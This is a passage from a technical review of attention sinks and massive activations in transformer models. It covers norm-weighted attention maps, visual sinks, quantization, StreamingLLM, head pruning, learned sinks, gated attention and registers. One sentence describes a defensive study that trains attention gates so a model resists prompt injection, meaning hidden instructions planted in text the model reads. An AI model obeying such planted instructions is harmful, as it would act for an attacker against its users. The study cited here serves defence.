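where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector and $W^O$ maps it back to the residual stream. In place of the weight $A_{ij}$, their norm-weighted map shows

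$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert.$$

On nearly the same BERT data, the separators and punctuation marks that dominated the ordinary attention map contributed little in the norm-weighted map. The rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

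Attention maps overstate the contribution of common words in BERT, as well as that of sinks. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length. Attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention maps from a German-English translation model with word alignments marked by people. For each English word, they took the most-attended German word as the model's match and counted the errors. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with norm-weighting, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% with plain weights and 60.4% with norm-weighting, so choosing the right layer reduced errors far more than norm-weighting did.

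Norm-weighting has limits too. Two long contribution vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, but both look important on the map. The method also leaves out the token's own vector in the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues later extended the analysis to the residual connection and layer normalization in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*.

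### Deleting the sink and renormalizing

A simpler remedy is to delete the sink from the map and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Whether this is safe depends on the question. When Clark and colleagues tested which word each head attended to most, they ignored the special tokens, and this hardly changed accuracy for most heads. The head that links direct objects to their verbs was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best rule of the form "pick the word two places back", which suggests that attention maps can contain information about grammar.

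Deleting the sink from an attention map and rescaling the remaining weights can hide how much a head contributes. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to a sink and 0.06 and 0.04 to two content words. After rescaling, the words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as in a second head that has no sink and gives them those weights directly. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the first head's output is only about a tenth as large as the second's.

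Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, made the same change inside a small model with one attention head. They trained it to leave some tokens unchanged, which requires attention to add nothing, and to erase others, which requires an active update. The first token was available as a sink. Tokens that should stay unchanged gave it 99.3% of their attention, and tokens that should be erased gave it 1.2%. The first token's value vector, measured after the output matrix, had length 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

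Setting the sink's value to zero, which is equivalent to deleting the sink and keeping the other weights as they are, left the error at 0.0187. Deleting the sink and renormalizing the other weights raised the error to 0.144, because tokens that needed no update now received one. So if a plot omits a sink of this kind, the remaining weights should keep their original size.

### Sinks that suppress and sinks that broadcast

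Not every sink has a short value vector. Fesser and colleagues distinguish suppressing sinks, which let a head add nothing, from broadcasting sinks, which add a substantial shared vector to many tokens. Both produce the same bright column on an attention map.

The length of the sink's value vector separates the two. Suppose a group of tokens each give the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of their attention, the head's outputs for them have length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

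$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

For example, if the sink receives 95% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.01, then the sink's value vector cannot be longer than 0.063. The other tokens share only 5% of the attention, which is too little to cancel a longer one.

A broadcasting sink leaves a further trace. If nearly all attention goes to one token, every row of the head's output is close to a multiple of that token's value vector. To check for this, the researchers computed the stable rank of the output matrix $U$,

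$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2},$$

which is the total squared size of the output divided by the part along its strongest direction. A value near 1 means that all tokens receive updates along nearly the same direction.

In the largest DINOv2 image model, most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the baseline length, which indicates suppression. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and outputs with a stable rank near 1, which indicates broadcasting.

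The team then changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final description of each image patch:

- For suppressing sinks, setting the value to zero had little effect. Inserting an ordinary token's value, or removing attention to the sink, disrupted the model much more.
- For broadcasting sinks, setting the value to zero changed the result substantially. Replacing it with the value of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value.

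Broadcasting sinks contribute a lot, but in the heads tested, most of that contribution is the same for every image. If such a sink falls on a patch of sky, a large norm-weighted value there does not show that the model used any information about the sky.

A broadcasting sink can also carry specific content. In another experiment, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to copy a transformed version of one selected token to all positions. Both layers attended strongly to that token, with average weights of 92.9% and 96.7%. They then replaced its value with that of the selected token from another sequence. In the second layer, this changed the outputs in almost exactly the direction expected if the new content had been copied (a cosine similarity of 0.94). In the first layer, the similarity was only 0.16, yet setting the value to zero in either layer ruined the model's performance.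 The two layers therefore used the token differently despite nearly identical attention to it, and identifying which one carried the content required an intervention.

These results come from toy models and image models. In language models, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has small value vectors, which is consistent with suppression but does not rule out broadcasting in particular heads.

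### Visual sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and passes them to a language model together with a question. Researchers often treat the attention from the question to the image tokens as a record of where the model looked. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested this on ten models from four families using V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images. V\* supplies a box around each object asked about.

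They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, these sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks largely unchanged.

Each of these models also has an ordinary sink in the text, usually the first token. Zhang and colleagues found that the visual sinks' keys point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. In four of the models, when they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image.

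This suggested a way to remove a visual sink without deleting its content. Let $\hat u$ be the direction of the text sink's key. The edit moves the sink's key $k_j$ along $\hat u$ until its component in that direction equals the median for image tokens:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j\cdot\hat u - \mathrm{median}_{j'}(k_{j'}\cdot\hat u)\big)\,\hat u.$$

The queries and values stay the same. The table gives the results for the four models that have visual sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt. The third column shows how often the most-attended image token lay inside the target box.

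| Model | Largest share held by one image token | Top token in target box | Text sink's share | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

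The attention map changed drastically, but the answers barely changed because the sinks' value vectors were short. In the layers where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the attention output.

The freed attention went back to the text sink rather than to the target. The target ranked first only because the sinks no longer outranked it. Zhang and colleagues also forced the sinks' attention onto the other image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention to the target up to 2.6-fold but did not improve accuracy. Even attention to the right object is therefore weak evidence of how much the model relied on it.

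The cleaned map still shows more accurately where the relevant object is. The researchers used it to choose part of the image, which they showed to the model again at higher resolution when the model became uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen part contained the target 90% of the time with the cleaned map and 22% with the raw one. Across seven models and four benchmarks, showing the model the chosen part again raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. Models without strong sinks gained about the same with either map.

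A high attention weight alone cannot distinguish a sink from the object the question is about, so hiding every image token with high attention can also hide the object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, when all tokens with more than 100 times an even share of attention were hidden, the top remaining token fell inside the object's box in 20% of cases, averaged over the upper half of the layers, compared with 45% for the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has no strong visual sinks, hiding tokens lowered the figure from 62% to 50%, because 85% of the tokens above the threshold were part of the object.

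The Gemma 4 models are an exception to the finding that visual sinks are inert. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the question's tokens often cannot attend to the text sink. A few image tokens then act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths. The vector they contributed was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the whole attention output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. When the researchers shrank the images so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Smaller images are also less detailed, so the window may not account for all of the drop.

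The edit can also lower accuracy by creating a new sink. In Qwen3-VL-2B, moving some keys in an early layer did this, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought accuracy back to 65%, within the normal variation between runs.

### When the sink is a parameter

Some models, including GPT-OSS, have a learned sink, which lets a head attend to no token. If $x_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ and $b$ is the learned number, the weights become

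$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{x_{ik}}}.$$

The weights on visible tokens now sum to less than one. The remainder is the head's idle share, which an ordinary model would have to put on a token such as the first one. The idle share varies from token to token even though $b$ is fixed. For a head with $b = 2.2$ and a single visible token, a score of 0 gives a weight of 0.1 and an idle share of 0.9, while a score of 4.4 gives a weight of 0.9 and an idle share of 0.1.

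A plot that shows only tokens omits the idle share. The map looks cleaner without the bright stripe, but the head may be just as inactive as before. If the plotting software also rescales each row to sum to one, both cases in the example show a weight of 1, and an almost idle head looks completely focused. Adding a column for the idle share solves this. The column is also easier to interpret than a visible sink, because the parameter has no value vector and so can only suppress the head's output, not broadcast information to other tokens.

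### What to report with an attention map

Authors who publish an attention map should first report the original weights, including those on sinks, and name the layers and heads, because averaging can hide the useful ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image token with the most attention lies in the target box in 80% of images at the best layer and in none at the layer where the sinks are strongest. In models that attend only to earlier tokens, the average also depends on which tokens it covers, because the first few can attend to little besides the start of the text. For this reason, Ran-Milo and colleagues measured GPT-2's sink using only attention from tokens in the second half of each text.

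A norm-weighted map should accompany the original, along with the length of each sink's value vector relative to those of other tokens. If the plot omits a sink, the caption should state the rule for choosing it, the share of attention it held, and whether the remaining weights were rescaled.

Showing that a token influenced the answer requires an intervention. Setting the token's value to zero tests whether the model needs that token's contribution, and swapping in the value from another input tests whether the specific content matters. A quick check before either is to ask the model an unrelated question about the same input, since tokens that stay at the top of the attention map are probably sinks.

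## How engineers work around, exploit and remove the artifacts

Engineers can work around massive activations and sinks in a finished model or put them to use. When training a new model, they can try to design it to avoid these artifacts. Most of these methods reduce the computing resources a model needs to run without making it better at anything. Gated attention mainly improves the model's predictions, by an amount that varies a lot between tests, and slightly increases the resources needed to run it.

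### Quantization around a spike

The 8-bit scheme described earlier spaces its levels evenly, and the largest value sets the distance between them:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|x|}{127}.$$

If the largest value is 3, the step is about 0.024, so a value of 1 lands on level 42. If the largest value is 1,000, the step is about 7.9, and every value below 3.9 in magnitude rounds to zero.

RMSNorm reduces the problem because most matrix multiplications take normalized vectors as input. In the earlier worked example, normalization reduces the spike to 57, while an ordinary token's entries stay near 1. But if both tokens share a quantization scale, the quantization step is 0.45, so an entry of 1 is only about two steps from zero.

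How much an outlier harms quantization depends on which values share a scale. If each token has its own scale, a massive activation harms only the sink token that carries it. An outlier dimension is large on nearly every token, so per-token scales don't help. Per-channel scales would help, but a matrix multiplication sums products over channels, and a chip can't add those products as plain integers if their scales differ.

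One workaround is mixed precision. The LLM.int8() method of Dettmers and colleagues computes the outlier channels, such as the six mentioned earlier, in 16 bits and the rest in 8.

Another is to move part of the scale into the weights. For a channel with activation $x_k$, weight $w_k$ and any positive factor $s_k$,

$$x_k w_k = \left(\frac{x_k}{s_k}\right)(s_k w_k).$$

If a channel's activations are about 100 and its weights are about 0.1, dividing the activations by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 gives 10 and 1, which are easier to quantize. The method suits outlier dimensions better than massive activations, because a factor large enough to bring one token's activation of 1,000 into range would shrink the same channel to almost nothing on every other token.

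Rotation works for both. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, then $(xR)(R^\top W) = xW$, so rotation changes the numbers to be quantized but not the layer's output. A suitable rotation spreads each channel's value evenly across all channels. In a vector with 4,096 channels, a single spike of 1,000 becomes $1000/\sqrt{4096} \approx 15.6$ in every channel. If ordinary content adds about 1 per channel, the quantization step falls from 7.9 to about 0.15.

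Engineers can also choose where the spikes occur. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes CushionCache, a method by Son and colleagues that puts a specially designed prefix before the text. The prefix acts as the sink and reduces the outliers. Since the prefix is always the same, engineers can compute its keys and values once and store them at full precision.

The same precaution makes sense for an ordinary sink in a quantized KV cache. Suppose a head gives the sink 90% of its attention and rounding lowers the sink's score by 0.5. The sink's share falls to about 85%, and the other tokens' combined share rises from 10% to 15%, so a nearly idle head adds about 50% more to the residual stream. Keeping four tokens in 16 bits avoids this and takes only about 0.01% more memory in a 4-bit cache of 100,000 tokens.

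Low precision can save a lot of memory in recent models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the models' parameters take 4.25 bits each. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, whereas at 16 bits it would need about 234 gigabytes. DeepSeek (2026) stores the KV cache of its V4 models with 16 bits for the channels that encode position and 8 bits for the others, which nearly halves the cache compared with 16 bits throughout.

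MIT HAN Lab speculates that GPT-OSS tolerates 4-bit weights partly because it has built-in sinks. Any link is indirect, because OpenAI quantized the weights, while the spikes occur in the activations. OpenAI also continued training with the quantized weights, so the model could adapt to the rounding.

### StreamingLLM

A chatbot that runs all day can't keep every earlier token in its KV cache. A sliding window limits the cache to the most recent tokens, but Xiao and colleagues found that the model breaks down once the window moves past the start of the text.

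The softmax denominator explains why. If the first token is a sink with score $x_1$, the weight on any other token $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{x_1} + \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{x_k}}.$$

If the sink holds 90% of a head's attention, discarding it removes 90% of the softmax denominator, so every other weight becomes ten times as large. A head that was almost idle then adds about ten times as much to the residual stream, and this happens in many heads at once.

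Xiao and colleagues' StreamingLLM method permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and slides the window over the rest. They tested LLaMA2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache. Perplexity was 5,158 with a plain window and 5.40 when four of the 1,024 places held the first four tokens. It was 5.60 when line breaks replaced those four tokens.

The number of tokens to keep depends on the model. The table shows perplexities with a cache of 4,096 tokens for LLaMA2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

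| Model | No initial tokens kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Only LLaMA2-7B clearly benefits from keeping more than one initial token. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models use several tokens as attention sinks when their training texts don't all begin with the same token. Keeping four is a safe default and adds almost no overhead. The table also shows that the breakdown when no initial tokens are kept is much milder in Falcon and Pythia than in the other two models.

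A second step lets the model continue past its training length. StreamingLLM numbers tokens by their place in the cache instead of their place in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, their positions are numbered 0 to 7. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the software stores the keys before rotation and rotates them at each step. This keeps the distance between any two tokens within the cache length. With both steps, Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models produced stable predictions over 4 million tokens.

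The method saves computation but does not let the model use a longer context. Xiao and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 22.2 times over the only alternative that also kept predictions stable, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. The model still loses everything that has left the window except the four initial tokens, so a user who asks about the start of a day-long conversation will not get a useful answer.

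According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added the method to its inference software in October 2023, Hugging Face added it to its main library in December, and NVIDIA added it to TensorRT-LLM in January 2024. It is still used for models with ordinary sinks. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the same method of keeping four initial tokens plus a window, and notes that learned sinks would require additional post-training.

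A model that learns which tokens to read can find the sink by itself. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the attention used in MiniMax-M3 in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and reads only 16 blocks for each query. At first they forced the model to include the opening block. When they removed this rule along with a forced local window, the model still selected the opening block in every layer and head, and most benchmark scores barely changed. Nearly every query selects the same early block, which would overload the processor responsible for it, so the software divides that block's queries among many processors.

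### Pruning idle heads

If a head sends nearly all its attention to a token with a short value vector, removing the head should do little harm. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored each head by its average attention to the beginning-of-sequence marker and removed the highest scorers, except in the first and last layers. The table shows the results of removing an eighth of the heads. The first measure is average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

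| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 34.8% → 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 36.6% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 75.0% → 54.3% |

Qwen3-4B lost most of its ability to solve the GSM8K mathematics problems when the heads were pruned, although the multiple-choice results made the heads look redundant. Two other pruning methods did even worse on GSM8K, so attention to the marker is a comparatively good guide to which heads matter least, but it doesn't show that those heads are useless.

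Part of the reason may be that Sok and colleagues chose the heads using multiple-choice questions, and a head that is idle on one kind of text can be active on another. A worked solution also takes many steps, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected heads separately for each input instead of using a fixed set. They compared 12 scoring rules on 14 models. On average, they could set the outputs of more than 12% of heads to zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, within one percent of the original.

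For most models, the best way to identify inactive heads was to compare the length of each head's output vector with those of other heads in the same layer. Checking only for attention to the first token missed more than 7% of inactive heads, because a head can also be inactive when it attends to several tokens with short value vectors.

Neither result yet makes a model faster. The length of a head's output is known only after the model has computed it, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set out to understand inactive heads, not to speed up models. Sok and colleagues removed heads by setting weights to zero, which by itself saves no time. They measured speed only after deleting whole layers with high sink scores. Deleting an eighth of the layers saved 7% to 13% of the running time, and a quarter saved 20% to 25%. Deleting layers hurt performance much more than removing heads did. Multiple-choice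 accuracy fell from 64.8% to 58.9% in Gemma-3-4B with an eighth of the layers deleted, and from 67.3% to 39.0% in Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter deleted.

### Learned sinks

Instead of borrowing a real token, a model can use a learned sink, the number $b$ in the softmax denominator described earlier. Factoring out the ordinary softmax weight $A_{ij}$ shows how it works:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{x_{ik}}} = A_{ij}\;\sigma\!\Big(\log\sum_k e^{x_{ik}} - b\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

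*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink is the same as ordinary attention multiplied by a gate that opens when the scores are high compared with $b$. In the earlier example with $b = 2.2$, the gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the score rises from 0 to 4.4.

The device uses one number per head, so the larger GPT-OSS model, which has 36 layers of 64 heads, needs only 2,304 numbers.

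OpenAI describes the learned number as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites a source for each. Off-by-one attention, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds a fixed 1 to the denominator, which is the same as setting $b = 0$. MIT HAN Lab writes that the model card "explicitly attributes" the design to StreamingLLM, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says the learned version reportedly made GPT-OSS more stable to train, but OpenAI's description of the architecture doesn't mention this benefit.

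A fixed 1 in the softmax denominator is a weak sink in a long text. If 1,000 tokens each score 0, it receives only 0.1% of the attention. To put 90% of its attention there, a head would have to lower every token's score to about −9.1. Xiao and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with different sinks and tested them in streaming use. The model with the fixed 1 had a perplexity of 19.90 with one initial token in the cache and reached 18.01 only with four. A model trained with a learnable sink token at the start of every text reached 18.01 with that token alone.

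Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) provides the clearest test of a learned sink. In this 309-billion-parameter model, 39 of the 48 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and the other nine attend to the whole text. This layout cuts the KV cache and the attention computation nearly sixfold for long texts. Xiaomi trained 32-billion-parameter models on 250 billion tokens each to choose the design. BBH in the table is a set of difficult reasoning problems.

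| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| 128-token windows, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |
| 512-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

The sixfold saving comes from the windows, and the sink makes up for the ability lost by using them. Adding the sink to the same windows raises scores by 3.4 points on MMLU and 3.7 on BBH, but not on GSM8K. The combination beats full attention by 1.0 point on MMLU and 1.4 on BBH. Xiaomi also reports that the 128-token design matches or beats full attention on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, but it did not include a version without a sink in those comparisons, so the sink's own contribution to long-text ability is unknown. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026)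 keeps the 128-token layout and refers readers to an earlier report for the rest of the design, so it probably keeps the sink as well.

DeepSeek confirms that its V4 models, which have up to 1.6 trillion parameters, also use a learned sink, with the same formula as above. It cites OpenAI and StreamingLLM for the idea. With a million tokens in context, the largest V4 model uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2. DeepSeek attributes these savings mainly to new forms of attention that merge the cache entries of several tokens into one, so they should not be credited to the sink. Merging also blends the first token with its neighbours, which may be one reason to provide a separate sink.

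Lai and colleagues also tested a learned sink for MiniMax-M3 but decided against it. In a 10-billion-parameter pilot model, the sink received most of the idle attention in some heads, while other heads kept sending it to the first token. Perplexity on AI agent tasks did not consistently improve.

The attention layouts may explain why Xiaomi and MiniMax reached opposite conclusions. With a 128-token window, the first token soon falls outside the window, so heads lose their natural sink and benefit from a built-in one. The same applies to GPT-OSS, which uses 128-token windows in alternate layers. MiniMax's model can select the opening block at any time, so it already has a working sink.

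It is also unclear how far a learned sink removes the older artifacts. The Qwen team's paper on outlier-driven rescaling found no massive activations in GPT-OSS, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b still relies on massive activations at the start of the text, with sinks that strengthen and weaken from layer to layer. They suggest two reasons. The learned sink has no value vector, so it can't add a constant to a head's output as a real token can. Layers with short windows, which can't attend to the first token, also alternate with layers that can. The two papers may disagree because they used different thresholds for what counts as massive.

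*Heads of Security* (2026) keeps GPT-OSS's learned sink frozen and trains extra gates on the attention scores to make the model resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Lowering the scores of all real tokens by the same amount, while leaving the sink's score unchanged, reduces a head's output without changing how it divides its remaining attention among those tokens.

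### Gated attention

Gated attention goes a step further by computing the gate from the current token with its own learned weights:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $Y$ is the heads' output, $X$ is the normalized hidden states and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. This is the conditional gate described earlier, which can replace the sink as a way to switch a head off.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants. The main tests used models trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any token. The table's figure for the largest activation is the average of each layer's maximum.

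| Variant | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Gate for each channel of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
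| Gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The best gating variant lowered perplexity by 4.4% and raised MMLU by two points, while increasing running time by less than 2%. Extra parameters don't explain the gain. The variant adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A version with one gate per head lowered it to 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters.

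Gates also reduced attention sinks in another model family, Pythia. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* compared 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models trained with and without gates and found that the gates reduced attention to the first token about 13-fold.

Gates also make training more stable. Qiu and colleagues trained deeper models with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and narrowed the feed-forward blocks of the gated models so that all the models had the same size. At a learning rate of 0.0053, perplexity was 7.363 without gates and 7.101 with them. At 0.008, training failed without gates, while the gated model's perplexity fell slightly to 7.078.

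In a shorter run at a learning rate of 0.008, the ungated model did not diverge, but its perplexity reached only 9.195, compared with 7.325 for the gated model. Adding sandwich norm, which also limits massive activations, lowered the ungated model's perplexity at that rate to 7.407, barely better than the 7.421 it reached at 0.004.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the stability comes from smaller activations. Models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. Around 1,000, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so adding 1 leaves the number unchanged. Around 94, they are 0.5 apart, so adding 1 does change it.

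Gates improve performance less in other settings. When Qiu and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly nine times as much text as in the main comparison, gates lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130, or 0.8%. They raised scores by half a point on MMLU, 1.1 points on GSM8K and 3.7 points on HumanEval.

*A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) also reports modest gains, from a test on 4.6 billion tokens with two random seeds. Perplexity fell from 6.790 to 6.771 with a gate on the attention output and to 6.759 with a gate on the values. Accuracy on four language tasks rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The test differs from the Qwen experiment because its gates used tanh, which holds an output near zero less readily than the sigmoid does.

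### How much of the gain comes from removing sinks

Sinks do not seem to have been holding the models back, because the models in the table above improve even when much of the sink remains. When all heads share the same gates, the first token still receives 30% of the attention, but the model gets 85% of the improvement in perplexity. With a gate that can't go below 0.5, the sink is almost unchanged at 45%, and the model gets nearly half of the improvement in perplexity and more than half of the improvement on MMLU.

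Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve sinks. In ordinary attention, a head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, with only a weighted average between them. The two matrices are therefore equivalent to a single linear map, which has low rank because each head has few dimensions. Adding a nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more.

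To test this, they left out the gate and applied RMSNorm to each head's output, which adds almost no parameters. Perplexity fell to 5.847, a drop about two thirds as large as the gate's, and MMLU rose to 60.15. The rest of the gate's gain may come from its ability to shut heads off, which also removes the sinks.

Removing sinks may matter most for long texts. Qiu and colleagues first trained their models to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, and the ungated model scored 79.5. The sink therefore seems to do little harm at lengths the model has trained on.

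They then extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model encodes position without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The ungated model also became much worse at lengths it had handled before. Its score at 32,000 tokens fell from 79.5 to 37.9, while the gated model's fell only to 72.9.

They suggest this happens because the ungated model depends on finely tuned scores between queries and the sink, which the change in position encoding upsets. A gate uses the token's own state, so the change affects it less. They did not test this explanation directly, and the nonlinearity could also contribute. The 27-point difference is the largest gain in ability in these comparisons, but it applies to a model stretched to four times its trained length. Further training at the longer length might reduce the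 difference.

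## Whether models built without sinks are easier to interpret

If a model had no sinks or spikes, interpretability researchers could skip many of the corrections described earlier. The best evidence on whether this works comes from image models, because DINOv2 is available both with and without register tokens, which take over the role of the high-norm patches. There is less evidence from language models, and most of it is indirect.

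### Register tokens

Most image models process a class token alongside the patches, and its final vector summarizes the whole image. Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm patches contain a similar summary. They trained classifiers on one token per image from the largest DINOv2 model. In one test, the classifiers identified car models with 10.8% accuracy from an ordinary patch, 85.2% from a high-norm patch and 91.5% from the class token. The model seems to reuse high-norm patches to store information about the whole image.

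Registers are extra tokens that give the model another place to store that information. They have learned starting values and enter the model with the patches, and users normally discard them at the end. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with four registers and with none. The registers removed the high-norm patches in all three, and in DINOv2 a single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps. The table shows the effect on four tasks, including object discovery, which means locating objects without labels by comparing patch vectors.

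| Model | Image classification | Labelling every pixel | Depth error (lower is better) | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% → 84.7% | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7% → 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% → 78.1% | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% → 84.8% | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3% → 55.4% |

Registers greatly improved object discovery in two of the models, but slightly worsened it in OpenCLIP. The other tasks changed little.

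### Adding a register without retraining

Retraining a large model just to add registers is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed how to add one to a finished model. In OpenCLIP, they found that the high norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on the affected patches. Their method has three steps:

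1. Run the model on many images and find the neurons with the highest average activation on high-norm patches.
2. Add an extra token to the input, with all its values set to zero.
3. For each of those neurons, copy its highest activation to the extra token and set its activation on all other tokens to zero.

The high norm then forms on the extra token instead of on the patches. The model still needs the high norm somewhere. Setting the neurons to zero without copying their activations reduced OpenCLIP's classification accuracy by about 20%.

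The added register worked nearly as well as trained ones. It raised DINOv2's object discovery score from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a version trained with registers. In OpenCLIP the score barely changed, as with trained registers. Jiang and colleagues also added a register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model. The model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, while the bright spots disappeared from maps of the language model's attention to the image. In one example, the cleaned map showed that the model had attended to the wrong place when asked about the man closest to the camera.

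### What registers do for sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan tested whether registers also solve the PC1 problem. They trained SAEs on patch vectors from layer 8 of DINOv2-base, using three random seeds for each model version. The two errors in the table are the shares of total variance and content variance that the SAEs did not reconstruct.

| Version | PC1's share of variance | Largest norm ÷ median | Total error | Content error | Features that recur |
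|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 57.2 | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
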